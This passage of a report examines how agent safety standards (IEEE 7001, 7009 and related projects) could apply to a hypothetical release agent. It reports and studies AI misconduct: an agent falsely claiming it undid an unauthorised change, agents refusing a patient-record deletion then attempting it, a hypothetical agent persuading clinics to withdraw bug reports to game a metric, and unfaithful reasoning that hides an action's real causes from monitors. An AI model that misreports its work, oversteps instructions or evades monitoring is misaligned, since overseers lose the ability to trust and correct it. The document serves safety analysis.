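2. Rewrite the objective as a "control tuple", a list of seven items that makes it concrete enough to inspect.
3. Score how well a check during operation could enforce it.
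4. Assign it to one or more layers: governance (who sets the goals, thresholds and exceptions), design, runtime, and assurance (audits, monitoring and incident reviews).
5. Name the evidence that the control will produce and the person or team accountable for it.

Koch writes the control tuple as

κ = ⟨*a*, *x*, *r*, φ, δ, ε, *o*⟩

where *a* is whoever acts, *x* is the type of action, *r* is the resource or outside effect to protect, φ is the condition to check, δ is the decision, ε is the evidence, and *o* is the owner. For the purchasing agent, the agent (*a*) creates a purchase order (*x*) against a vendor record (*r*). If the vendor is on the approved list (φ), the control allows the order, and otherwise it denies it (δ). The control keeps a signed record of the decision (ε), and the procurement department is responsible for it (*o*).

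Most of the judgment comes in the third step. A norm is a good candidate for a runtime check if software can observe everything relevant before the action, the rule is clear-cut, and a later review would come too late. The check must also not interrupt useful work so often that people bypass it. The vendor rule does well on all of these criteria, as does a rule that a person must approve any purchase above EUR 5,000, a figure Koch chose only as an illustration.

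Fairness, proportionality, social impact and public acceptability are hard to capture in simple tests because they depend on context and human judgment. One of Koch's five requirements for the purchasing agent is that its supplier ranking be "fair, explainable, and contestable". No simple test before each purchase can establish that, so Koch assigns it to the design of the ranking, periodic audits, and human review of exceptions. In general, Koch sends ambiguous or high-impact decisions to a person.

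Even a precise rule can fail if it is applied to one action at a time. Two orders of EUR 3,000 to the same vendor would each pass the EUR 5,000 check, although together they exceed the limit. Koch stresses that an agent can look harmless at every step and still do something unacceptable overall, so a good check also has to take into account what the agent has already done.

Koch has not tested the method on a real agent. The method is mainly useful for showing which part of a norm an engineer can already build and which part still needs a decision from someone else.

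### The method applied to the release agent

IEEE 7001 is easier to translate into requirements for agents than the ISO documents because its levels already describe features of a system. For accident investigators, Level 2 requires a dated record of inputs, commands and outputs. An investigator should be able to use this record to reconstruct what the release agent received, what people told it to do, and what it did.

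The IEEE 7009 objective here comes from the abstract, which concerns "effective fail-safe mechanisms", not from a particular clause. For the release agent, it could mean that a bad deployment must not cause unacceptable harm to clinics. No program can evaluate "unacceptable", so the company has to set a limit first. Suppose it agrees with the clinics that a faulty deployment should never stop bookings for more than five minutes.

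| Part of the tuple | 7001: investigator level 2 | 7009: limiting harm from a deployment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actor (*a*) | The release agent | The release agent |
| Action (*x*) | Any tool call that changes something | Deploying a new version |
| Resource (*r*) | The code, the live system and customers' inboxes | The clinics' booking pages |
| Condition (φ) | The log has saved the request, the time and the version of the instructions | The tests have passed, the old version is ready to restore, and an outage monitor is running |
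| Decision (δ) | Allow; deny if the log can't save the entry | Allow; deny if a condition fails; ask an engineer if the update changes stored data |
| Evidence (ε) | The log entry, with the result added afterwards | A record of each condition and the decision |
| Owner (*o*) | The head of engineering | The manager responsible for the live system |

The logging rule suits a runtime check because the control loop can check whether the log has saved an entry, and nobody can reliably recreate a missing entry after an accident. But the rule is stricter than level 2, which requires a log but doesn't require the agent to stop when the log breaks. If the log's disk fills up overnight, an urgent fix will have to wait for an engineer. The company could limit the disruption by blocking only actions that change something, so the agent can still read reports and run tests.

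A check in the control loop also can't produce the whole record. Level 2 includes user commands, one of which is an order to stop. If the engineer on duty shuts down the loop, it may stop before recording the command. Whatever system the engineer used has to record it instead, so this part of the record depends on how that system is designed.

Level 4, which requires a log of the reasons for high-level decisions, would be harder to translate into a check. A check can block a deployment if the field for reasons is empty, but it can't establish that the text in the field is the real reason. Koch lists this kind of problem under "policy fidelity", which is whether a control keeps the meaning of the original objective or narrows it into something misleading.

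The 7009 control needs a second mechanism for faults that appear after deployment. Suppose the outage monitor makes a test booking every minute and, after three failures in a row, restores the old version, which takes another minute. If a fault begins just after a successful test, the third failure would come about three minutes later, and bookings would resume within about four minutes. That meets the limit and is much shorter than the nine-hour outage in the earlier example.

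The monitor detects only faults that make the test booking fail. If a new version accepts bookings but puts them on the wrong day, every test could succeed while patients turn up when nobody expects them. The company would need a broader test, and people would still have to review incidents to find out what it missed. Emails need a different safeguard because the company can't take one back once a clinic has read it. The company could hold any email about an outage until a person approves it.

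This exercise supports the case for specific requirements. Both standards are worded generally, so neither gives the release agent a five-minute limit or rules for broken logs and emails. The company can set these itself, but a competitor could choose an eight-hour limit and also describe its agent as fail-safe. A variant for agents couldn't set one limit for all industries, but it could require every company to state its limit and show how it tested that limit.

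### Safer Agentic AI Foundations

The Agentic AI Safety Experts Focus Group's *Safer Agentic AI Foundations* is a broader attempt to list what agents need. The group's 25 experts published this early draft in May 2024. In their "weighted factors" method, they identify drivers, which make an agent safer, and inhibitors, which make it less safe. They then weight the main factors by relative importance and divide them into smaller ones.

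The draft has eight drivers. Goal alignment, which concerns whether an agent pursues what people intended, has the highest weight, and growth in agents' capabilities is the strongest inhibitor. The weights can help a company decide where to focus, but they don't establish how much of any factor is enough.

The group chose goal alignment to demonstrate how a factor could have its own criteria for satisfaction. The factor has eight drivers of its own and four inhibitors, several of which are easy to apply to the release agent:

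- Transparency of goals means that people dealing with the agent can find out its goals, including intermediate ones. The release agent's goal is to fix a bug, and an intermediate goal is to make the tests pass. Engineers would want to know if it planned to do that by deleting a test.
- Goal adjustability means that people can correct the goals. The company could change the instructions halfway through a trial run and see whether the agent follows the new ones.
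- Difficulty in maintaining agreed goals is an inhibitor. It covers changes in circumstances, such as a clinic that starts opening on Fridays while the agent's notes still list it as closed.

These factors are more specific to agents than the 2021 outline of 7001's levels for users and investigators, which covers behaviour, decisions and reasons but doesn't mention goals. The draft also has more detail on stopping than IEEE's public description of 7009. Under "graceful shutdown", it includes a shutdown's effects on third parties, keeping the shutdown as local as possible, and recording the system's state. Another factor requires people to define, before the agent starts, when a task is finished and what to do if it becomes impossible or undesirable.

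Much of the draft is still too vague to test. It recommends that systems make themselves safe and wait for instructions, under the motto "if in doubt, stop!" An assessor would need to know what counts as doubt, and whether the agent may stop with a deployment half finished. The draft also lists a "culture of safety" as a factor, but two assessors could easily disagree about whether a company has one.

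Watson and Hessami, who lead the group, have since expanded the framework into a book, *Safer Agentic AI*. The framework now has nine drivers and seven inhibitors. Most of the drivers match those of 2024 under slightly different names. The clear addition is responsible governance, which covers accountability, compliance and oversight. The framework is not an IEEE standard, so a company can't claim conformity with one by following it.

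Some of the same people worked on the IEEE standards. Nell Watson, who chairs the group, co-wrote the 2021 paper on the draft of 7001 and is a credited author of the published standard. Ali Hessami and Zvikomborero Murahwi co-wrote *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard*. These are three of the 34 contributors whom Watson and Hessami name. People who knew the two standards well put so much work into a separate framework for agents, which is some evidence that additions are needed. The evidence isn't strong, because the same people also specialise in writing frameworks.

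### IEEE's new projects on agents

IEEE is writing standards for agents, but the main ones are separate from 7001 and 7009. The three projects below belong to the Computer Society's Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee and were still listed as active projects rather than finished standards.

IEEE P3709, authorized on 10 September 2025, has the most general title, *Standard for Framework and Technical Requirements of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Its two-sentence scope includes a technical framework that "addresses commercial utilization" and specific technical requirements, but doesn't list the requirements. It mentions neither transparency levels nor fail-safe behaviour, although a scope this short does not rule out either.

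Three months later, on 10 December 2025, IEEE authorized P3777, the *Standard for Benchmarking and Performance Metrics of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents*. It will define metrics, test procedures and rules for reporting results. The word "transparent" in its scope describes the assessment, not the agent, so an agent could have an openly documented score and still provide no information an investigator could use. The scope also lists robustness, an agent's ability to keep working under difficult conditions, as a possible subject for benchmarks. Robustness is related to failing safely but different, because a fail-safe agent limits the harm when it stops working properly.

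P3777 could still help fill a gap in both older standards. Its drafters prefer "objective, binary evaluation measures wherever possible", much like the yes-or-no tests in 7001. If they included a benchmark that deliberately breaks a deployment and checks whether the agent's safeguards restore service within a stated time, buyers could compare fail-safe mechanisms directly.

IEEE authorized P3931, *Standard for Agent Description, Discovery, and Registry (ADDR) Interoperability*, on 26 March 2026. It deals with how agents and their operators find other agents, and will specify a machine-readable description of each agent, registries to hold the descriptions, and ways to search the registries. It will also cover withdrawing an agent's entry and detecting misleading descriptions.

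The scope of P3931 comes closest to fail-safe language, with "support for fallback and degradation strategies". But the phrase appears among the methods for finding and matching agents, so it probably concerns what happens when no suitable agent is available, not what a working agent does after it breaks a booking page. The scope doesn't mention transparency levels, and it excludes trust scores and shared governance policies.

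None of the three scopes covers what a 7001 or 7009 variant for agents would provide. The drafts could go further than the scopes, but a company can't plan around unpublished requirements.

### Whether more standards would fragment the field

The main objection to writing new requirements is that there are already too many overlapping projects on agents. Besides the three above, IEEE is working on a *Standard for Technical Requirements of Knowledge Management Agents* and a project on agents for materials research. The approvals of May and June 2026 added one on industrial agents, and the September agenda included proposals for several more.

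| Project | Subject | Responsible committee | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P3794 | Knowledge management agents | Knowledge Engineering | Authorized November 2025 |
| P3933 | Agents for materials research | Artificial Intelligence | Authorized February 2026 |
| P3945.3 | Industrial agents in manufacturing | Smart Manufacturing | Authorized by June 2026 |
| P1968 | Governance of autonomous AI agents | Virtualized and Software Defined Networks | Proposed for September 2026 |
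| P3225.05 | Architecture for an "Internet of Agents" | Blockchain and Distributed Ledgers | Proposed for September 2026 |
| P4161 | Agentic software engineering | Software and Systems Engineering | Proposed for September 2026 |

The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, also has a draft on collaboration between agents, *Requirements and Framework for AI Agent Collaboration for Foundation Models* (2025). It has begun work on agents connected to physical devices, according to its *LS/i on the initiation of a new work item* (2026).

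The overlap could cause problems. P3794 will define an architecture with modules for memory, planning, tools and actions, and P3709 could easily define a different architecture for the same parts. P3945.3 will define maturity levels, so a buyer who hears that an agent is "level 3" may not know whether that refers to its maturity or its transparency. A small company like the one that runs the release agent might sensibly ignore all of these standards.

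Supporters of additions can reply that a 7001 variant would not be a parallel standard, because it would keep the same definition of transparency and the same five stakeholder groups. An assessor could therefore still compare an agent with a robot vacuum cleaner. IEEE could also revise the variant's details every few years, as agents change, without reopening the definitions for every other system.

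IEEE is making some effort to coordinate its committees. Galpin (2026), in *The IEEE Computer Society Standards Activity Newsletter*, asks committee chairs to pass on news of each other's projects and lists a project to define common AI terms. But the newsletter covers the Computer Society's committees, and the Vehicular Technology Society led the work on 7001. IEEE 7009 is more closely connected, because the committee proposing P4161 jointly sponsored it.

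The reply is a convincing defence of the 7001 drafters' plan, but not of what IEEE has done so far, which is to start separate agent projects and no 7001 variant. The new projects could still use the older standards. For example, P3931's drafters could add fields to each agent's description to record its 7001 level for each stakeholder group and who is responsible for stopping it. A clinic's software supplier would then have to fill in those fields, or leave them visibly blank, before listing its agent in a registry.

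## The case that the comparison with machines fails

More specific requirements help only if engineers can show that an agent meets them. Sceptics doubt that they can, because engineers developed their safety methods for machines whose behaviour and surroundings they largely controlled. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) describes established safety practice as centred on such control, and argues that giving AI tasks like clinical diagnosis challenges that practice.

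Sceptics dispute four assumptions behind the comparison with machines: that engineers can specify behaviour in advance, set bounds on the operating conditions, tell failure from normal operation, and estimate the strength of a protective layer.

### Specifying behaviour in advance

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines a failure as a departure from specified or expected behaviour, so somebody has to know what to expect in order to recognise one. Engineers often list a machine's functions, which would be a short list for nextVac's hospital vacuum cleaner, and ask what would happen if each output were late, wrong or absent.

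*ARGOS* (2026), a paper on robots that follow instructions in ordinary language, argues that this approach fails when users' open-ended requests determine what the machine does. The release agent has the same problem, because "deploy a version" is one item on its list of functions but the version can contain almost any code. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) concludes that designers cannot list an agent's possible failures in advance.

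Many expectations are also too obvious to write down. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes an incident in which a developer asked a coding agent to set up cloud services for a development dataset. The agent chose an enterprise database at $375 a month without checking how much data there was. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30.

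The robots in *ARGOS* show that this isn't really a difference between hardware and software, since a robot that accepts any request is harder to specify than a program that only restarts a server.

### Setting bounds on the operating conditions

An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work safely. For a driverless car, it might be dry motorways in daylight. If it starts to rain, a sensor can detect the change and the car can pull over.

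Bensalem and colleagues extend the idea to agents by adding conditions such as who may authorise an action and which privacy rules apply. An agent can leave its domain because the world changes or because the model produces a new kind of plan. They want an agent's guarantees to weaken gradually as it drifts, which requires measuring the drift. Engineers can measure speed and distance, but have no adequate way to measure differences in meaning. "Cancel the duplicate bookings" and "cancel the bookings" differ by only one word but mean very different things, and a stranger could put either in a bug report.

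People can also be wrong about where the boundary is. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models gaining access to real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic later explained that the instructions had described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet.

### Telling failure from normal work

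Many fail-safe mechanisms act only after something has detected a problem. Detection is difficult with agents because a failed run can look much like a successful one.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, measured how difficult it is to detect failed agent runs. They used simulated airline and retail customers and judged each run by the final state of the database. The scores below give the probability that a detector rates a random failed run as more suspicious than a random successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

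| What the detector uses | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Another language model's judgment of the run | 0.43 |
| How far the text differs from that of successful runs | 0.55 |
| Unusual structure in the run | 0.62 |
| Repeated actions | 0.67 |
| Number of steps | 0.72 |
| How far the model's internal activity differs from that in successful runs | 0.79 |

Counting steps detected failures better than either detector designed for agents' runs. Most failed runs contained no single fatal action. Instead, the agent stopped early and politely handed the customer to a human, which is also how some successful runs ended. When Naagarajan and Streif looked only at failures without a tool error, the best score fell to 0.62. But the agents failed in about 90% of runs, so they were much weaker than the agents companies use in late 2026.

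An agent can also turn an error into plausible but false output. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, calls this "fail-plausible" behaviour. In Wu's personal-assistant system, a bug saved a web error page instead of news items, and the model wrote an industry analysis of an imaginary crisis. All the automated tests passed. Wu documented 22 silent failures over eight weeks, and a person reading the output found about 70% of them. But only four of the 22 were fabrications, and many of the others were familiar software problems, such as a skipped deployment step.

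False reports of success occur in widely used products too. Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed 547 safety failures among public complaints about coding tools and rated 326 of them high or critical. In one case, a developer told an agent only to add code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, then falsely reported that it had undone the change. These complaints show that such failures happen, but they don't measure how often.

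### Malfunction and competent pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent can also cause harm by doing the wrong thing competently. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a game-playing agent trained on levels where a coin was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles but went to the old location. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines such cases as those in which a system has the abilities it needs for the intended goal but its behaviour fits some other goal. This can happen even when the designers specified the goal correctly.

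The specified goal can also be a poor substitute for the intended one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

Suppose the company tells the release agent to keep the number of open bug reports low. The agent could email clinics reassuring advice that persuades them to withdraw their reports, without fixing the bugs. *TrajAD* (2026), a paper on detecting anomalies in agents' runs, lists invalid tool inputs, infinite loops and redundant actions as common signs of trouble. The emails would involve none of these. If the agent had always worked this way, a detector trained on its past runs would classify the emails as normal.

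*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) expresses the distinction mathematically:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is a consistent deviation from what people intended, and variance is inconsistency between attempts. Suppose an outage lasts 5 minutes. An agent that always reports 2 minutes has a bias of −3 and no variance, while one that reports 2 or 8 minutes with equal probability has no bias and a variance of 9. Both have an average squared error of 9. Running each agent several times and comparing its answers would expose the inconsistent agent but not the consistently wrong one. Redundancy, one of engineers' main defences, therefore gives little protection against a wrong goal that every copy shares.

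Making the agent more capable may not help either. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that an agent with a biased goal and a better model of the world can plan more competently towards the wrong result.

The two kinds of failure can be hard to tell apart in practice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) notes that a wrong goal often makes a system perform badly, and that companies are unlikely to deploy a system whose goals are very wrong. Some safeguards also work regardless of the cause. A monitor that makes test bookings will detect a broken booking page whether the agent malfunctioned or pursued the wrong goal. To catch the reassuring emails, someone would have to check whether the reported bugs still exist.

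### Estimating the strength of a protective layer

Engineers can inspect a roadside barrier for rust and crash a vehicle of known weight into it to test its strength. A white paper from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York argues that the guardrails on AI models have no comparable strength that people can inspect and measure. The university's announcement of the paper, *New white paper* (2024), suggested that the popular idea of guardrails may be too simple.

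A guardrail on a model might consist of training it to refuse certain requests, or of adding a second model that screens emails. The company could test the screening model on 10,000 emails and count its mistakes, but the result would apply only to similar emails. Unlike drivers who hit a roadside barrier, attackers are trying to get through and can keep changing their wording. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* that a persistent attacker may need to succeed only once.

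Engineers who combine several layers still need to estimate how likely each one is to work. Bensalem and colleagues propose three layers, which check an agent's plan, its surroundings and its actions. If the layers work with probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and *p*<sub>3</sub>, the probability that all three work is at least *p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> + *p*<sub>3</sub> − 2. If each probability is 99%, this lower bound is 97%. But the probabilities are hard to estimate because each step of a run depends on earlier ones, and engineers have to estimate them again whenever the developer updates the model.

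Layers that use the same model may also fail together, just as one dirty lens could disable both the mine drone's navigation and its fallback. If a second copy of the release agent's model checks the agent's emails, it may miss the same errors as the copy that wrote them.

Testing alone provides little confidence that a system will keep working. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if engineers know nothing else about a system, *n* hours without a failure give only about an even chance of another *n*. If engineers already have 95% confidence that the system contains no faults, they can expect roughly 10*n* more. That prior confidence comes from examining how the system works, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for AI. So after three months without a failure, the release agent would have about an even chance of another three, and only if its work and its model stayed the same.

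### Agents that refuse and then act

In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) looked for unstable behaviour in seven older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. Each model could read and write files and run Python code for up to ten turns. Two of the four tasks were dilemmas: whether to move a patient up a waiting list to save a child, and whether to inflate profits by 15% to prevent a bankruptcy. The third task was to delete a patient's record "just for fun", and the fourth was a legitimate request to calculate average profit.

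Yu and colleagues define "safety drift" as refusing a request and later acting on it. They tested for it by comparing separate scores for each run's text and actions. They define "operational hallucination" as repeating actions without regard to the real state of the task, and they counted three identical tool calls in a row as a sign of it.

On the deletion task, four of the seven models refused in words but then used their tools anyway. In one run, the agent called the deletion unethical and illegal, read the patient database several times, and then tried to run code to delete the record. Agents got stuck repeating themselves in 5 of 14 dilemma runs, 3 of 7 deletion runs and 1 of 7 legitimate runs.

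The study is a diagnostic pilot, so it can show that these failures occur but not how common they are. The reported results include only one run per model on each task. On the dilemmas and the deletion task, any tool call counted as unsafe, so reading the patient file scored as badly as trying to delete a record. The comparison of text and actions covers a whole run, so it doesn't measure gradual drift.

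The results support the narrow claim that a written refusal is poor evidence of safe action. They don't show that safety engineering can't work for agents, and Yu and colleagues don't believe that either. In every reported run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 took no action after refusing the deletion and didn't get stuck. The paper attributes the failures to design choices. One was to let the loop continue after a refusal, and a few lines of ordinary code could change that. Yu and colleagues propose a separate supervisor that checks each tool call. When they replayed the recorded cases of safety drift, its logic flagged every one before the agent changed anything. This is a weak test, though, because they reused the code that had scored the runs.

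### What safety engineering can still do

Safety engineers can reply that they have long considered more than broken parts. Bloomfield and Rushby note that many major accidents, including the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, involved unexpected interactions between components that met their requirements. Aviation also has development rules for controlling design errors. An instruction to minimise open bug reports is a design error that a careful review could find, but a goal that a model acquired in training is harder to find because it appears in no document.

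Engineers have also long used commercial software of uncertain quality in critical systems by surrounding it with guards. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes a design in which a simple monitor checks a complex function. The monitor has to meet the strictest development requirements, so the complex function can meet looser ones. For the release agent, the guard could be code in the deployment tool that blocks updates while clinics are open. Engineers can inspect and test that code without understanding the model, which answers the York objection for this layer, provided the agent has no other route to the live system.

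Doshi and colleagues apply this approach to an agent that reschedules meetings. In their example, the agent tells coworkers a meeting's new time and accidentally reveals that the user has an appointment for a sexually transmitted disease. Doshi and colleagues start from what each affected person could lose, then write rules such as "private data must not enter an email to someone not entitled to it". Software outside the model enforces these rules before each tool call. In a simplified mathematical model, an automated search found leaks without the rules and none with them. The search covered only runs of limited length, and the rules work only if the data has correct privacy labels. Doshi and colleagues accept that general-purpose agents are hard to specify and that some high-stakes settings may have to exclude agents.

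Given these replies, much of the comparison with machines still holds. A company can't specify everything the release agent will do, but it can specify actions the agent must never take. It can limit the agent's accounts, data and working hours, though not the meaning of the text the agent reads. It can also estimate the strength of a guard much better when the guard is ordinary code than when it is another language model.

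The assumption that engineers can recognise failure is the hardest to defend, because guards and backups themselves depend on it. Fenn and colleagues point out that a backup helps only if the main system's failure is detectable. A test booking can reveal a broken page within minutes, but no comparable test can show that a fluent, friendly email has persuaded a clinic to stop reporting a real fault.

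## Whether an agent's logs and explanations show why it acted

If the release agent persuaded a clinic not to report a real fault, the clinic would want to know why the agent did so. Two levels of IEEE 7001 depend on being able to answer that question: investigator level 4, which requires logged reasons, and user level 3, the "why?" function.

A language model can easily produce text that seems to satisfy both. People disagree about whether that text gives the real reasons for an action. Optimists can point out that many models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act, which the robots of 2021 didn't do. Sceptics reply that this reasoning is only more output, and that the model may have chosen the action for some other reason. The dispute matters because the draft of 7001 requires information to be honest and relevant to the causes of an action.

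### Three records of one deployment

Suppose the release agent deploys a new version at 2:14 a.m. and a clinic's booking page goes down. The company could have three different records of the agent's decision to deploy.

| Record | Where it comes from | Example | What it can prove |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action log | Ordinary code in the control loop copies every input, tool call and result | "02:14 deploy; result: success" | What the model received and requested, and what the tools returned |
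| Prior reasoning | The model writes it before requesting the tool call | "The tests pass and night deployments are allowed" | That this text existed before the request |
| Later explanation | A model receives the log and a question about it | "I deployed at night to avoid disrupting patients" | That a model produced this account from the log |

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of record-keeping for agents, recommends recording which tool an agent selected, the inputs it passed, the output it received, and how that output affected later reasoning or actions. Code can copy the first three exactly, but the fourth is a causal claim that copied text can't establish. For example, a log might show that a clinic marked its report "URGENT" an hour before the deployment, but not whether the word affected the deployment.

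Reasoning that the model wrote before it requested the deployment could have caused the request, because that text was in its input at the time. An explanation written later came too late to affect the request. When it writes that explanation, the model usually has only the log of what happened at 2:14 a.m., so it has to work out a plausible reason much as an outsider would.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes a simple case in which a model's later explanation was wrong. Researchers examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku while it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary calculation with something like a lookup table for adding numbers of about that size. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one, and didn't mention the lookup table.

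Barez and colleagues propose four conditions for an explanation to be faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what led to the output:

- Causal relevance: changing a step in the reasoning should affect the conclusion.
- Causal dependence: the conclusion should come from the stated reasoning, not from an unstated motive.
- Completeness: the explanation should include every critical cause.
- Soundness: the reasoning should follow appropriate standards, such as logic or the law.

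IEEE 7001 doesn't require explanations to be complete. If the passing tests and the word "URGENT" both influenced an agent's decision to deploy, an explanation that mentions the tests but omits "URGENT" could arguably qualify. It wouldn't qualify if the agent would have deployed regardless of the test results.

### Experiments with planted hints

Researchers can't look up a model's true reasons, so they often give it a known reason to choose an answer and check whether its explanation mentions that reason. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a statement that the answer was C. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should have mentioned it. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's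 about 39%.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download. The 498 questions covered many academic subjects, including graduate-level science. Young used six kinds of hint, including a user's suggested answer, a visual pattern, and information that the model supposedly obtained improperly. The hints influenced 10,276 answers in 41,832 runs. Among these answers, the share whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a newer relative of R1. A model's family and training predicted this share better than its size did.

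These results are better than those of 2025, but an investigator needs to know whether the reasoning given for one particular decision is faithful. Even at 89.9% faithfulness, about one in ten hint-driven answers come with reasoning that omits the hint, and nothing in the text marks which ones. Longer reasoning isn't a sign of faithfulness either, since Young notes that unfaithful reasoning in the 2025 study tended to be longer than faithful reasoning.

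Young also compared the models' reasoning with their answers. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers. This is a crude measure, and nobody had asked the models to explain themselves in their answers. Still, the gap suggests that a clinic that sees only the agent's email could miss a cause that an investigator would find in the log.

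The release agent could easily receive similar hints, such as a receptionist writing, "Your engineer told me it's the calendar code." The agent might then edit the calendar code and give technical reasons without mentioning the remark. Hints that appeal to a user's opinion had one of the lowest acknowledgement rates in Young's tests, at 53.9%.

There are good objections to these experiments. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites an argument by Zaman and Srivastava that a model may leave a hint out of its reasoning because it had limited room to write, which makes the account incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem. The scoring is also uncertain. When Young applied three scoring methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

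*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes unfaithful explanations that appeared without planted hints. Models used different lines of argument to defend the same answer to logically contradictory questions. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely so.

### Whether the model needs its reasoning

Written reasoning is probably more trustworthy when the model can't do the task without it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that support this.

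Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested the idea on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They trained a probe, a small program that predicts a model's final answer from its internal activity partway through the reasoning. They also gave the reasoning so far to a second language model to judge whether the text had indicated an answer yet. If the probe can predict the answer long before the second model can, the tested model is still writing out steps after it has more or less settled on an answer.

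Boppana and colleagues measured how differently the two accuracies changed as the reasoning went on. A score near zero means they rose together, so the text kept pace with the internal activity.

| Model | Easier questions, mostly recall | Graduate-level science |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

On the easier questions, much of the written reasoning was for show. Stopping it once the probe could predict the answer with high confidence shortened the text by up to 80% with similar accuracy. On the harder questions, the text was much more informative, especially for DeepSeek-R1. Backtracking and other changes of direction appeared almost only in responses where the probe detected a large internal shift, so they seem to reflect real uncertainty.

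This suggests that the release agent's reasoning is better evidence of why it acted during a difficult repair than during a routine deployment. But a routine deployment can also take down a booking page, and the agent's reasoning would then be weaker evidence.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found that models can leave important influences out of their written reasoning even when they need that reasoning to complete a task. However, the largest model it tested had only 31 billion parameters, compared with DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion.

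Most of these experiments end with an answer to a question, but an agent also has to act. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, studied agents in a poker simulator with a correct reference action for every decision, and tested separately whether an agent's conclusion followed from its reasoning and whether its action followed from its conclusion. The link between reasoning and conclusion was weaker. One agent, running on a Claude Haiku model, sometimes stated a rule, estimated the inputs correctly and then drew a conclusion that contradicted the rule. In 99.5% of these cases it erred on the side of caution. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically cut these errors from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. An investigator who read only the rule in the log would therefore be wrong about why the agent made some of its decisions.

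Newer models may also need their written reasoning less. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what three leading developers had disclosed by October 2026. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra through its reasoning, and said the model can do many more tasks without written reasoning. Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than earlier models, though it still found the reasoning legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

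Developers may also withhold the raw reasoning, partly because competitors could use it to train their own models. The company that runs the release agent rents its model, so the agent's log might not contain the full reasoning.

### Testing a reason by changing the input

A more reliable way to test a reason is to change one thing and run the decision again. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this for odd behaviour they found in ordinary conversations. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", which didn't match how the code used them. When the researchers changed the names to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the original names were evidently the cause.

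An investigator could do the same with the 2:14 a.m. deployment, using a copy of the scheduling system. If the agent deploys at once in 27 of 30 runs with the clinic's original report, but in only 3 of 30 with the word "URGENT" deleted, the word had a large effect, even if only the tests appear in the agent's reasoning. If the count stays at 27, the investigator can rule out the word as the explanation and try another.

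Rerunning the agent costs little. A complete investigation by Karvonen and colleagues cost about $1 to $2 in model fees, although a long agent run would cost more. But the log must contain everything the model received, including the memory file as it was at the time, and the developer must still offer the same version of the model. Reruns show what the agent tends to do under certain conditions, which isn't quite the same as what happened on one occasion.

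Reading a model's internal activity isn't yet a good substitute. Karvonen and colleagues asked another AI system to predict from a transcript whether a particular edit would change the behaviour, then gave it one of three tools that translate internal activity into words or labelled features. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two main models tested. The tools' output often mentioned both the feature of interest and the behaviour, but one tool's output explicitly connected them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

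Training a model to predict how edits would change its own behaviour worked better than training it to give open-ended explanations, which had mixed results. The improvement in prediction also carried over to new kinds of prompts. A company could therefore trust an agent's answer to "would you have deployed without the word 'URGENT'?" more than its answer to "why did you deploy?", and it could check the first answer by experiment.

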